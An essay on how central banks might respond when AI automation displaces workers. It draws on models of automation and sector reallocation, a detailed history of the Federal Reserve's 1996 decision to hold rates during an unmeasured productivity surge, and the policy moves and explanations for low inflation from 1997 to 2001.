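Automation can raise inflation even as it raises productivity. When AI takes over some tasks, firms want fewer workers at the current wage and will employ everyone only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut pay, so most of the fall has to come from higher prices. If real wages need to fall by 2 percent and pay stays the same, prices have to rise by about 2 percent.

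In the model, the upward pressure on prices comes from the cost of capital. Firms want machines for more tasks, but the supply of machines takes time to grow, so each machine earns a higher return. As firms build more machines, workers become more productive and inflation falls slightly below target.

During the early phase, the central bank must either let inflation rise to keep everyone employed or raise interest rates to keep inflation at target, which puts people out of work. Inflation above target is then a poor guide to whether spending is too high, because inflation rises even when output is exactly at potential. This result depends on the displacement effect being larger than the productivity effect at first. A technology that raised productivity a lot from the start could lower inflation instead.

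### What a rate cut does when firms can choose machines

A rate cut makes equipment cheaper to finance, which might encourage firms to replace workers. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $10 to handle a claim, and software would cost $10.50 per claim, including interest on the loan to install it. If lower rates reduce the software's cost to $9.50, the insurer will replace the clerk.

An earlier paper, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2021), models how this choice affects employment. A rate cut increases spending, so firms need more workers. It also increases automation, so they need fewer workers for the same output. The increase in spending usually has the larger effect. But if machines are about to become cheaper than people for many tasks, a cut can cause so much automation that firms want fewer workers overall.

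This requires a large and lasting cut, because firms choose equipment for years ahead and a small change in interest rates rarely alters the choice. It also requires technologies that firms could use but haven't yet adopted, which a rapid AI surge could easily create.

Fornaro and Wolf simulated a one-point rise in the real interest rate that fades by half each year. Employment and inflation fall at first. Firms then invest less in automation and need more workers for each unit of output, so the labour market overheats and inflation rises above normal. A large rate cut could do the opposite, adding jobs at first and reducing them later. Their numbers are only illustrative. Ferlaino (2026), in *The Dampened Automation Buffer*, argues that standard models of this kind exaggerate how much firms replace machines with workers when rates rise, and that they overstate both the initial fall in employment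 and the later rebound.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the same economy can have full employment at either high or low interest rates. High rates are compatible with full employment only because firms automate little and wages are low, whereas low rates come with more automation and higher wages. Using high rates to protect jobs from AI would therefore keep workers less productive and worse paid.

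### Letting inflation rise while workers change sectors

If displaced workers need to move to other industries, some inflation above target can help them. *Monetary Policy in Times of Structural Reallocation* (Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2021) shows why, using a model with two sectors, which we can call restaurants and home delivery. Each employs half of all workers and receives half of all spending. Then customers want to spend 52 percent on delivery and 48 percent on restaurants.

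Delivery firms already employ everyone who can do the work, so they can't produce more than 50. If prices stay the same, restaurants sell only 46, and almost 4 percent of the workforce is unemployed. Restaurant wages and prices could fall until customers came back, but workers resist pay cuts. Delivery prices could instead rise by about 8 percent, which would make restaurants relatively cheap and raise average prices by about 4 percent.

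The central bank can bring this about by allowing more spending. It has to weigh the harm from inflation against the harm from unemployment, and the best policy generally accepts some of both. An average inflation target handles this trade-off poorly because it treats price rises that help the economy adjust the same as any others.

The result also depends on how workers decide to move. When a cook leaves the restaurant business, the cooks who remain have a better chance of finding work, but she doesn't take this benefit to others into account, so too few workers move. If wages can rise in the growing sector, easier monetary policy raises them and attracts more workers. If wages there can't rise, easier policy only makes staying in the shrinking sector more comfortable, and the central bank should set tighter policy than it otherwise would. Guerrieri and colleagues leave open which effect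 is stronger in practice.

Two features of the model make it a weaker guide to AI. First, all prices and wages become flexible after one period, so inflation can't persist and the public has no reason to stop trusting the target. A central bank that has already missed its target for years would take a bigger risk. Second, the restaurants lose customers, whereas the insurer has lost none. Extra spending on insurance would go mostly to software and would not bring back the clerks. Higher wages in growing industries might still attract the clerks if they could do the work.

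### Cook's argument

In February 2026, when unemployment was 4.3 percent, Cook warned that rate cuts might not reduce AI-caused unemployment without adding to inflation. She was considering a productivity boom in which growth stays strong while workers lose their jobs. Her argument applies to the insurer's former clerks if they can't do the jobs that are open.

But if customers returned, restaurants would rehire the cooks who lost their jobs when the clerks stopped eating out. A rate cut could bring customers back, even if none of them were clerks. So a rise in unemployment can include both people monetary policy can help and people it can't. Cook's argument is strongest if other spending, such as AI investment, has made up for what the clerks no longer spend.

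The shift of income to owners gives another reason to cut rates. In the same speech Cook, like Jefferson, noted that r* could fall if well-off people received a larger share of income. If it does and the central bank leaves its rate alone, policy becomes tighter. A cut might then be right even if it could not get any displaced clerks rehired, because it would stop weak spending from putting other people out of work.

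### When unemployment rises from 4 to 6 percent

Suppose that r* is 1 percent, inflation is on target at 2 percent, and both unemployment and the NAIRU are 4 percent. The version of the Taylor rule that uses unemployment is:

policy rate = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + (NAIRU − unemployment)

This gives 1 + 2 + 0 + 0, or 3 percent. The table shows the new policy rate for different values of the NAIRU if unemployment then rises to 6 percent. In the last column, automation has also lowered r* by one point. Based on the New York Fed's estimate, a fall of 2.5 points in the labour share would lower r* by about that much if the link worked in that direction.

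| NAIRU | Unemployment due to weak spending | Policy rate | Policy rate if r* also falls to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 2 points | 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1 point | 2% | 1% |
| 6% | None | 3% | 2% |

The bank should cut rates by two points if the NAIRU is still 4 percent and leave them unchanged if it has risen to 6 percent, unless r* has fallen. If the NAIRU is 5 percent, the bank should cut by one point and expect unemployment to settle at that level.

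Misjudging the NAIRU in either direction does harm. If the bank assumes that it is 4 percent when it is really 6, the bank sets an interest rate of 1 percent instead of 3. Employers then compete for too few suitable workers, and inflation rises. If the bank assumes 6 percent when the NAIRU is really 4, 200 people in a town with 10,000 workers stay out of work unnecessarily. A bank that can't tell which case it faces could cut the rate to 2 percent, which would be at most one point wrong if r* hasn't changed, and then watch wages and vacancies.

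At the 0 percent rate in the top row, the central bank would have little room to respond to a further fall in spending, because it can't cut its rate much below zero. In one of Fornaro and Wolf's simulations, automation eventually pushes the economy into this position. Output stays below potential, and a slump in investment lowers potential output as well.

### What training and income support can do

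A central bank sets one interest rate for everyone, so it can't direct jobs to claims clerks. But if training prepares the clerks for vacant jobs, the NAIRU falls, and the central bank can help them into work without adding to inflation. Guerrieri and colleagues find something similar for a subsidy that pays workers to move to the growing sector. In their numerical example, the subsidy eliminates unemployment and leaves inflation much lower than interest rate policy alone could. A subsidy won't help a clerk who can't learn the new job, though, and training takes time.

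Income support reaches people who can't find work at any interest rate. It lets the clerks keep eating out, which protects the cooks' jobs. But it doesn't lower the NAIRU. If the NAIRU has risen to 6 percent and total spending hasn't fallen, income support adds to demand, and the central bank may have to raise its rate. The support may still be worthwhile for the clerks, but it won't reduce unemployment.

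Fornaro and Wolf favour subsidies that pay part of firms' wage costs, or equivalent cuts in taxes on labour. These lower inflation by reducing the cost of employing people, and support spending by raising workers' income. In their model, a tax on the owners of capital funds the subsidies. When spending is weak, the subsidies encourage investment because firms can sell more. At full employment, they push up interest rates and reduce investment. A government that introduced them during the AI investment boom would therefore slow investment in the equipment meant to make workers more productive.

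## The documentary record: the decision to hold rates in 1996

In 1996 the Federal Reserve had to decide whether to raise interest rates during a productivity surge that official statistics did not yet show. Unemployment was falling to a level at which the Fed's staff expected inflation to rise. Greenspan argued for waiting because he thought computers had made workers more productive and too nervous to ask for big raises. The FOMC kept its rate at 5.25 percent until March 1997, though many members who voted to wait had reasons that did not depend on computers. Inflation stayed low, and revised data later showed that productivity had been growing about six times as fast as first reported.

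### The economy in mid-1996

The FOMC had recently acted against inflation before it appeared. Between February 1994 and early 1995 it raised its rate from 3 to 6 percent, although inflation had been trending lower beforehand, as Kliesen noted in *Risk Management in Monetary Policymaking* (2023). It then cut the rate in three steps to 5.25 percent because forecasts pointed to a sharp slowdown, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

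The slowdown didn't last. Laurence Meyer, in *Inside the FOMC*, recalled his first meeting as a Fed governor, in July 1996. The staff reported that the economy had grown at a rate of about 3 percent in the first half of the year, while potential output was growing at only 2 percent.

At that meeting the staff put the NAIRU between 5.5 and 6 percent. The latest unemployment figure was 5.6 percent, so the labour market already seemed about as tight as it could safely get. Unemployment then fell to 5.3 percent in June and, after a small rise in July, to 5.1 percent in August. That was the lowest rate in seven years, as Tran reported in *How the Fed helped the US* (1996). The staff expected inflation to stay above the levels of recent years.

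The version of the Taylor rule that uses unemployment shows roughly how much the estimate of the NAIRU mattered to the decision. Consumer prices excluding food and energy rose at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the first half of 1996. With Taylor's original r* of 2 percent and unemployment at the NAIRU, the rule gives a policy rate of 5.2 percent, almost exactly the rate the Fed had set. With unemployment at 5.1 percent and the staff's NAIRU estimates of 5.5 to 6 percent, it gives 5.6 to 6.1 percent, which implies a rise of about half a point.

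### Greenspan's evidence for faster productivity growth

Greenspan inferred productivity growth from profits. Suppose a firm's hourly pay rises 3.5 percent in a year and its prices rise 2 percent. If productivity grows 0.5 percent, unit labour cost rises 3 percent and its profit margin shrinks. If the margin stays the same, productivity must have grown by about 1.5 percent, and if the margin widens, by more. In the mid-1990s pay growth picked up somewhat, inflation did not, and margins were high. Greenspan concluded that firms were producing more per hour of work than the statistics showed.

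He had been looking for signs of this for years. In a 2004 speech quoted in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010), he recalled that orders for high-tech equipment had picked up in 1993, when the economy was sluggish. He took this to mean that plant managers expected the equipment to pay off. He had already suggested a reason at an FOMC meeting in December 1992, when he said that firms had owned powerful computers for years but only now had software that let them reorganise their work around the machines.

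Reports from businesses supported him. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996) for September mention major productivity gains in many industries, which members attributed to restructuring and new equipment. In November Jerry Jordan, president of the Cleveland Fed, relayed a report that new steel mills were so much more productive than the old ones that they were likely to lower prices.

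The official figures showed only weak productivity growth. Fed staff economists Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman found a reason to doubt those figures by breaking the data down by sector. Productivity was growing strongly in manufacturing, but in unincorporated businesses, most of them in services, measured productivity had been falling for many years.

If productivity grows 1 percent a year in the whole economy and 2 percent in corporations, which account for three-quarters of the economy, it must fall 2 percent a year in the rest of the economy. At that rate, a dentist who treated 12 patients a day would treat only 8 after twenty years, despite having better drills and a computer. The FOMC found this implausible and concluded that statisticians were probably overstating price increases in services and so understating output.

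Jordan described one way this could happen. If statisticians measure a self-employed consultant's output by the hours she works, her measured productivity can never grow, and any increase in her fee counts as inflation. The Fed's staff thought the consumer price index overstated inflation by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

The sector figures show that official statistics understated productivity growth, but not that true growth had picked up. Productivity in these services had looked implausibly weak for years before any computer boom. According to Anderson and Kliesen, Fed governor Wayne Angell made a similar complaint in 1986, when the staff believed that trend productivity growth was only a little over 1 percent. The staff kept its estimate, and later data put average growth in the 1980s at 1.4 percent a year. If the FOMC had cut rates because of Angell's doubts, it would have been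 counting on a surge that never came. Greenspan's evidence from orders and profits was more useful for judging when growth had picked up, because it had changed recently.

### Workers' fear of losing their jobs

In July, Greenspan gave the Senate a second explanation for low inflation. Greenspan (1996), in *The Federal Reserve's semiannual monetary policy report*, argued that new technology was quickly changing which firms survived and which skills employers wanted. Workers worried about whether they could find another job, so they accepted smaller raises than they once would have in such a tight labour market. As evidence, he pointed out that few people were quitting to look for other work, which people usually do when jobs are plentiful.

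Greenspan did not expect workers to keep accepting smaller raises in exchange for job security. A clerk who would normally ask for 4 percent might settle for 3 this year to keep her job, and perhaps again next year. Eventually, a little more security would no longer be worth another small raise. Her pay would then grow at the normal rate again, but from a lower level than if she had never settled for less. The NAIRU would be lower while workers were making this trade. Greenspan told the senators that there were already signs in the wage data that this phase might be ending.

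There was little evidence that job insecurity was holding down pay. Wages were growing more slowly than the Fed's equations predicted from the unemployment rate. But Michael Prell, who was in charge of the staff's forecast, told the FOMC in November that he saw no clear evidence that people were unusually uncertain about their job prospects by historical standards. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting* (1996) records his remarks and Greenspan's concession that job security might be a proxy for some other cause.

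There were possible explanations for the slow growth in labour costs besides workers' fear of losing their jobs. Employers' health care costs were growing more slowly, which held down total labour costs. Firms were also tying more of their workers' pay to profits. Greenspan noted that large increases in profit-linked pay need not be inflationary, because the pay falls again when rising costs reduce profits.

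The more workers' fear held down pay, the less productivity growth Greenspan needed to explain low inflation. If pay rises 3.5 percent, prices rise 2 percent and margins hold steady, productivity must be growing by about 1.5 percent. If fear keeps raises down to 2.5 percent, productivity growth of 0.5 percent is enough. How long low inflation would last depended on which explanation was right, since workers could regain their confidence even if computers kept improving. But for the next few months, either explanation was a reason to wait.

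### The case for raising rates

Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted for a small rate rise in both July and September. In the past, long periods of tight labour markets had eventually brought rising inflation. He thought rising inflation could also endanger the expansion this time, and that the Fed should begin to deal with the risk early. Members who favoured a rise warned that waiting might require a larger and more disruptive one later.

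Meyer was surprised by how passionately Greenspan argued for a new economy, and was not convinced. In November he told the FOMC that the latest figures on labour costs were too good to be true. Four-quarter wage growth had risen over the past year from 2.8 to 3.3 percent, or from 2.7 to 3.4 percent excluding sales workers, whose commissions are volatile. Slower growth in benefit costs was offsetting some of the increase, and firms might absorb more of it for a while by accepting lower margins, but he expected neither to continue indefinitely.

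Janet Yellen, then a governor and later the Fed's chair, focused on the NAIRU. By November the staff had lowered its estimate to 5.6 percent, which she considered a sensible response to two years of surprisingly low inflation. She agreed that the NAIRU had fallen below 6 percent, but thought it hard to argue from the available data that it was as low as 5.2 percent, the unemployment rate at the time. Both she and Meyer said the Fed might be "living on borrowed time". Yellen also saw benefits in a tight labour market. Firms such as Marriott were training unskilled workers and teaching them English because they couldn't find enough people who already had the skills.

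Despite their worries, Meyer and Yellen voted to hold rates in July, September and November. Meyer said in November that even if the staff was right, labour costs would accelerate only modestly, so the Fed would have time to respond.

The firmest calls for a rate increase at that meeting came from regional bank presidents who had no vote that year. All twelve presidents take part in the discussion, but only five vote. Alfred Broaddus of Richmond and Thomas Melzer of St. Louis both wanted a quarter-point increase. Broaddus feared that inflation might start to rise the following year while unemployment was also rising, which would make a rate increase much harder. Melzer objected that inflation of 3 percent was already too high, and that the Fed shouldn't count on a slowdown to lower it. Thomas Hoenig of Kansas City also leaned toward an increase, and Cathy Minehan of Boston could have supported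 a quarter point, but both accepted Greenspan's recommendation to hold.

### The votes from July to November

| Meeting | Latest unemployment rate | Vote to hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2–3 | 5.6% (May) | 11–1 |
| August 20 | 5.4% (July) | One member opposed |
| September 24 | 5.1% (August) | 11–1 |
| November 13 | 5.2% (October) | 12–0 |

In July the majority thought that any pressure on prices would build slowly, and that the Fed could reverse it with a fairly small rate increase. They noted that the real policy rate was only slightly below its 1995 peak, so policy was not obviously loose. Important data were due within weeks. The Federal Reserve minutes for July mention workers' fears about job security as a likely reason for modest pay raises, but don't list faster productivity growth among the reasons to hold. Members still agreed to lean towards an increase, by telling the New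 York Fed, which carries out their decisions, that a rise before the next meeting was more likely than a cut.

In August members also worried about financial markets. The last few changes had been cuts, so investors might take a surprise increase as the first of many, and long-term rates could jump just as growth was slowing. The Federal Reserve minutes record a dissenting view that any overreaction would be brief, and that it was better to risk one than to let inflation get worse.

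The September decision was the closest. Unemployment had fallen again, and investors expected a rate increase. At this meeting, the FOMC discussed the implausible service-sector figures at length. A few members who voted to hold said it was a close call and that they could have supported a slight increase. Market interest rates fell immediately after the Fed announced that it had left its rate unchanged.

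By November the economy had slowed. The staff estimated that output had grown at an annual rate of 1.9 percent in the third quarter, held back by weak consumer spending. The latest figures on labour costs and prices were better than members had feared. Stern, who had voted for a rise in September, called recent developments "generally pleasant surprises" and joined the majority. Greenspan thought the period of unusually low wage growth was ending, but he wouldn't "bet the ranch" on it. He recommended keeping the lean towards a rate increase because the labour market was still tight.

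William McDonough, the president of the New York Fed and the FOMC's vice chairman, voted to hold rates, although he said his bank had found no convincing reason to think that productivity gains were absorbing higher labour costs. Part of his reason was the New York Fed's research, which suggested that labour costs had little direct effect on about half of the consumer price index, including energy and existing housing. Labour costs mattered most for labour-intensive services, where pay had not yet accelerated.

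*How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) credits Greenspan with convincing the FOMC almost single-handedly that the economy was changing in ways the data and models had missed. According to the St. Louis Fed, his views probably prevented rate increases in 1996. That is most believable for September, when several votes were in doubt. In November, the slowdown could have led the FOMC to hold rates without him.

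### What the figures showed then and later

The statistics available in late 1996 would have made almost anyone doubt that a productivity surge was under way. The table shows four-quarter growth in output per hour, using data from the St. Louis Fed.

| Four quarters to | First reported | Later revised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 1995 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Third quarter of 1996 | 0.4% | 2.5% |

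The first reports made it look as if productivity growth had almost stopped. After revision, the same data show it speeding up.

The error also made unit labour cost appear to rise faster than it had. Melzer told the November meeting that pay and benefits had risen 2.9 percent. Unit labour cost would therefore have risen about 2.5 percent over the year if productivity had grown 0.4 percent, but only about 0.4 percent if productivity had grown 2.5 percent. Based on the original figures, firms were absorbing a cost increase that they might soon pass on to customers, but after the revision there was hardly any increase to pass on.

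Some members suspected at the time that the figures were wrong. Jordan said it was inconceivable that productivity had not grown at all in the third quarter. Susan Phillips, a governor, noticed that the figures were inconsistent. If wages were rising and productivity was flat, either profits should have been falling or prices rising faster, and neither was happening. But members could not tell from this how fast productivity was really growing. Anderson and Kliesen describe the FOMC as learning first from anecdotes, then from a growing mistrust of the data and forecasts, and only at the end from revised statistics. Outside forecasters were slower still. The President's economic advisers, in a report prepared during 1995, projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year through 2002.

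The revision shows that Greenspan was right about productivity, but not that he had enough evidence in 1996 to be sure, or that productivity was the main reason inflation stayed low.

### If productivity was undercounted, so was output

Even if the statistics were wrong, that does not by itself show that rates should stay low. The economist Dean Baker, writing in *The American Prospect*, objected to a *New York Times* account that said Greenspan had seen that the economy could grow faster than people thought because productivity was growing faster than the official figures implied. Baker pointed out that if statisticians were undercounting output per hour, they were also undercounting output, so the economy was already growing faster than people thought.

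Two equations show why this matters for interest rates:

output = productivity × hours worked

potential output = productivity × sustainable hours

Correcting productivity raises actual and potential output by the same percentage, so the output gap stays the same. Suppose a bakery's books show 1,000 loaves a day, and a recount finds that it is baking 1,050. If the bakers were working overtime before the recount, they still are, so the bakery has no spare capacity even though its bakers are more productive than the owner thought.

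The Fed's staff had also noticed that output might be undercounted. Prell told the November meeting that income figures suggested considerably more growth than spending figures. Angell had already said in 1986 that if service-sector productivity was stronger than measured, the economy was doing better than measured.

Baker thought the real disagreement was over how far unemployment could fall before inflation picked up. A long-standing measurement error can't settle that, because if official figures had understated productivity growth by one point a year for decades, they had also done so in all the earlier periods when low unemployment led to higher inflation. The Fed's rules of thumb were based on those periods, so they would already have allowed for the error.

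At the November meeting, Greenspan told his colleagues that inflation would rise if wages began to grow faster than productivity, however badly they were underestimating productivity. Prices and profit margins showed no sign of this yet, which reassured him. Doubts about the official statistics helped explain why they conflicted with the evidence from prices and margins, but the case for waiting depended on that evidence.

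### What else the argument needed

Productivity could lower the NAIRU only if its growth had really increased and pay was slow to catch up. Suppose workers get raises of 4.5 percent when unemployment is at the NAIRU. If productivity growth increases from 1.5 to 2.5 percent and raises stay the same, inflation falls from 3 to 2 percent.

Employers could now compete harder for workers, and unemployment could fall until raises reached 5.5 percent, without pushing inflation back above 3 percent. But once workers got used to the faster growth and expected 5.5 percent raises even at the old unemployment rate, the NAIRU would return to its original level. A central bank that counted on the lower NAIRU for too long would end up with rising inflation, even if productivity kept growing at the faster rate.

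Workers' insecurity could have lowered the NAIRU even without faster productivity growth, though also only for a time.

The argument also depended on firms passing their savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. Members repeatedly heard that competition made it almost impossible to raise prices, even for firms whose wage bills were rising. This was probably the best-supported part of the argument, since reports from across the country agreed and the broad price indexes had been drifting down since 1993.

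Finally, demand had to stay within the economy's new capacity. In November Lawrence Lindsey, a governor, worried that investors were already spending the gains. He calculated that share prices made sense only if profits kept growing 13 percent a year for another five years, while output, including inflation, had grown just 4.2 percent over the past year. Hoenig, Minehan and Yellen also spoke of a possible bubble or euphoria in financial markets. Weak consumer spending had eased the pressure for the moment. If consumers had spent their stock market gains that autumn, the same productivity growth might not have kept inflation down.

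All of this supported holding the rate, and nobody at the November meeting proposed a cut. The FOMC didn't lower its rate as inflation fell, so the real policy rate rose to around 3 percent in 1997, about as high as during the tightening of 1994 and 1995, according to the St. Louis Fed. A central bank that cut rates today because it expected AI to raise productivity would go further than Greenspan did.

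## What followed from 1997 to 2001 and why inflation stayed low

Faster productivity growth never led the Fed to cut its rate in the 1990s. After the pause of 1996, the Fed raised the rate once, cut it during a financial crisis in 1998, and then raised it by 1.75 percentage points in 1999 and 2000, while productivity growth was still strong. By then Greenspan thought the productivity boom was increasing demand faster than supply. Inflation stayed low for most of this time, partly because productivity grew faster than pay and partly because oil and imports became cheaper.

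### From the 1997 increase to the 2001 recession

| Date | Change (points) | New policy rate | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1997 | +0.25 | 5.5% | Strong demand might raise inflation |
| Autumn 1998 | −0.75 | 4.75% | Financial crisis |
| June 1999 to March 2000 | +1.25 | 6% | Demand was outgrowing supply |
| May 2000 | +0.5 | 6.5% | Demand was still outgrowing supply |
| From January 2001 | −4.75 | 1.75% by January 2002 | Weak economy, then recession |

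*The Greenspan Era*, a paper on Alan Greenspan's years as Fed chairman, reports that unemployment fell below 5 percent in 1997 and stayed there for more than four years. The FOMC raised its rate seven times between March 1997 and May 2000, contrary to the paper's claim that the Fed did not tighten.

Policy also tightened without a vote, because the FOMC kept its rate above 5 percent while core inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell from about 3 percent towards 2. Musalem notes that this approach became known as opportunistic disinflation. When inflation falls for other reasons, the central bank tries to keep it at the lower level, but it doesn't cause a slump to bring inflation down.

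The March 1997 rate increase was a precaution. A month earlier, Greenspan told senators that core inflation was only 2.5 percent, but that temporary factors were doing much to keep it low, above all workers' fear of losing their jobs. That fear might have been easing, because people had become somewhat more willing to quit. The Senate Banking Committee's *Federal Reserve's First Monetary Policy Report for 1997* (1997) also records the case for leaving rates alone. Senator Paul Sarbanes argued that a long spell of low unemployment was helping people leave welfare. In West Virginia, which had not changed its welfare policy, the rolls had shrunk by a third since 1994 as unemployment fell from 8.9 to 6.8 percent.

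The FOMC cut its rate in 1998 to protect the wider economy from financial crises, and the cuts had nothing to do with productivity. The crises had spread from Asia to Russia and Brazil, and Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, had nearly collapsed. The damage didn't reach the wider economy, and in June 1999 the FOMC began to raise the rate again.

Consumer price inflation was between 1 and 2 percent from 1997 to early 1999. Anderson and Kliesen report that it rose to between 3 and 4 percent in 2000. Oil prices accounted for part of the rise. In March 2000 Meyer still described core inflation as well contained, but he wanted to tighten policy before it rose.

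The Fed raised its policy rate by half a point in May 2000, to 6.5 percent. In June Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, suggested that this might be enough. He put the long-run real interest rate at about 4 percent and core inflation at 2 percent, which implied a neutral policy rate of about 6 percent. The Fed's rate was already half a point above that, and he warned his colleagues about overshooting.

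The Nasdaq share index, which contains many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and lost about half its value by the end of the year. As late as August, the Fed's staff saw few signs that the investment boom would fade. On January 3, 2001, the FOMC held a conference call about weak data on jobs, profits and sales, and began cutting interest rates. A recession followed that year, even though the technology really had made workers more productive. Productivity growth normally falls in a recession, but it rose during this one.

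### Broaddus's case for higher real rates

Alfred Broaddus, the president of the Richmond Fed, had been making a different argument about productivity since May 1997. Wolman (2026) traces it through the FOMC's transcripts in *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*. Broaddus accepted that faster productivity growth could hold inflation down for a time. But he also expected it to raise r*, for the same reason that r* rises in the models of an expected surge. Real rates had to rise so that households and firms would be "content to wait" for the extra output.

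In 1997, Marvin Goodfriend, an economist at his bank, and Robert King, a consultant there, quantified this, arguing that real rates would have to rise by at least as much as trend productivity growth did. Productivity in nonfinancial corporations grew 1.9 percent a year from 1971 to 1995 and 3.1 percent a year over the next four years. If r* started at 2 percent, as Taylor assumed, the extra 1.2 points would have raised it to 3.2 percent. The real policy rate in 1997 was already about 3 percent, so by this measure policy was close to neutral.

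If r* responds more strongly to growth, with a σ of 2 in the earlier formula, it would instead have risen to 4.4 percent, and a real policy rate of 3 percent would have been more than a percentage point too low. Broaddus had a good argument about the direction of r*, but the FOMC could not have used it to determine how far to raise rates.

His forecasts also went wrong at first. He voted against the majority in November and December 1997 because he wanted tighter policy, and he predicted that inflation would rise. By May 1998 it had not, as he admitted to his colleagues. He then offered evidence that did not depend on inflation. New equipment should earn its highest returns early in an investment boom, before firms have installed much of it, so real interest rates should be higher on short loans than on long ones. They were about equal, which suggested to him that the Fed might be holding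 short rates down. This evidence was weak because long-term rates usually include extra compensation for risk, so they could have matched short rates even if investors expected short rates to fall.

By May 1999 he could point to purchases by American households and firms, which had grown 6.5 percent in 1998 and were growing at an annual rate of 7.5 percent, faster than any reasonable estimate of what the economy could sustain. He wanted an immediate quarter-point increase to reverse a cut that many members had regarded as insurance against the financial crisis. Meyer questioned whether faster productivity growth was reason enough to keep all the 1998 cuts once the crisis had passed. In June both said that real rates might have to change even when inflation was on target and output was at potential, which Taylor's original rule does not allow for.

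The Fed staff got a similar result from their model. When they raised productivity growth in the model by one percentage point for ten years, inflation improved only temporarily, and real interest rates had to rise because investment and consumption grew ahead of supply.

### How share prices raised demand

Greenspan reached a similar conclusion from the stock market's effect on spending. In June 1998 he told the FOMC that as productivity accelerated, investors expected higher profits and bid up share prices, which made shareholders feel richer and spend more. Productivity was also holding down costs, so inflation could be surprisingly low even when demand was stronger than expected. He called this a "virtuous circle".

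By November 1999 he was more worried about it. If productivity raises everyone's income by 3 percent and people spend the same share of it as before, demand grows no faster than supply. But when share prices rise, shareholders also spend some of their gains. Suppose a family earns $60,000 a year and owns $200,000 of shares, which rise by 20 percent. If it spends 3 cents of each dollar gained, it buys an extra $1,200 of goods, worth 2 percent of its income, although nobody has produced any more. The extra goods have to come from abroad or from people who were out of work.

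Greenspan pointed out that the FOMC could detect this problem without knowing potential output. Leaving aside changes in working hours, output can grow faster than productivity and the labour force combined only if unemployment falls. Unemployment was falling, so demand was growing faster than supply, however fast productivity was rising. Eventually employers would run short of people to hire, and pay would rise faster than productivity.

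Even so, Greenspan moved slowly. In October 1999 he persuaded the FOMC to wait, warning that its models might wrongly indicate overheating when the expansion was harmless. In February 2000 he proposed only a quarter-point increase, because a bigger one might "crack" the stock market. In May he asked for half a point because productivity was still accelerating, though he saw very little evidence of rising inflation. He had used faster productivity growth to argue against a rate increase in 1996, but now he thought an increase was needed because that growth was leading people to spend more.

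The weak point in this argument was the uncertain size of the wealth effect, the extra spending that comes from higher share prices. Greenspan acknowledged that the New York Fed and the Board's staff disagreed about it, and Anderson and Kliesen found no evidence of a strong effect in the material the FOMC received. In August 2000 the staff concluded that investors had already anticipated the latest productivity gains, so those gains would not raise share prices further. A central bank that raises rates because of share wealth therefore needs evidence that shareholders are spending more as a result of it.

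### Productivity that outran pay

For years, unemployment and inflation fell together, which the Fed's models had not predicted. One explanation is that productivity growth picked up and workers took time to ask for matching raises. Laurence Ball and Robert Moffitt developed this explanation in 2001. In *The NAIRU in Theory and Practice* (2002), Ball and Mankiw considered it the most promising reason for the fall in the NAIRU.

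Faster productivity growth may have lowered the rise in unit labour cost by about 1.9 percentage points in 1998. Hourly pay in nonfinancial corporations rose 4 percent and productivity rose 3.8 percent, so unit labour cost rose only 0.2 percent. If productivity had grown at its old rate of 1.9 percent and pay had still risen 4 percent, unit labour cost would have risen 2.1 percent.

That comparison overstates the effect if slower productivity growth would also have led to smaller raises. But David Stockton of the Fed's staff told the FOMC in February 1998 that productivity hardly helped to predict raises in the short run, as the explanation requires. Greenspan wondered whether accelerating pay was instead raising productivity by making firms try harder to save labour. If so, the tight labour market was producing some of the productivity growth, and a rate increase would have reduced that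 growth.

The data available at the time gave economists reason to reject the explanation. Gordon (1998) dismissed stories about a new economy because measured productivity growth had not accelerated much in the 1990s. Later revisions to the data showed faster growth, which removed that objection.

Many economists explained the low inflation by saying that the NAIRU had fallen. This mostly restates the puzzle, because economists estimate the NAIRU from how inflation behaves at different unemployment rates. In 1997 Staiger, Stock and Watson estimated that it had fallen by about a percentage point since the early 1980s, to between 5.5 and 5.9 percent. By the end of that year unemployment was 4.7 percent, and inflation was still low.

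Staiger, Stock and Watson had earlier shown that estimates of the NAIRU were imprecise. Their 1996 paper, *How Precise are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?*, gave a typical 95 percent confidence interval of 5.1 to 7.7 percent for the NAIRU in 1990. In the version of the Taylor rule that uses unemployment, moving across that range changes the policy rate by 2.6 percentage points.

*Prices, Wages and the U.S. NAIRU in the 1990s* (2001), by the same economists, found that the usual relationships between unemployment, pay and prices had been stable after allowing for gradual trends in unemployment and productivity growth. It concluded that lucky supply shocks and changes in firms' power to raise prices were poor explanations. However, its method allows the normal level of unemployment to drift down without explaining why, which is much of what needs explaining. The paper suggested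 that the relationship between the unemployment trend and productivity growth might provide the answer.

### Cheap oil, cheap imports and other luck

Mankiw (2001), in *U.S. Monetary Policy During the 1990s*, attributed much of the decade's success to luck. He measured food and energy shocks as the difference between total and core inflation. On average, they lowered inflation by 0.2 percentage points a year in the 1990s but had raised it by 0.6 points a year in the 1970s. The Fed was lucky mostly because it faced no severe shocks in the 1990s, when the worst one added one point to inflation, compared with more than four and a half in the 1970s.

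Mankiw counted the unexpected acceleration in productivity as luck too, so his account is compatible with the previous one. He also gave the Fed some credit, because in the 1990s it typically raised its rate by 1.4 points when core inflation rose by one point. In each of the previous three decades it had raised the rate by less than 0.9 points, so the real policy rate fell as inflation rose.

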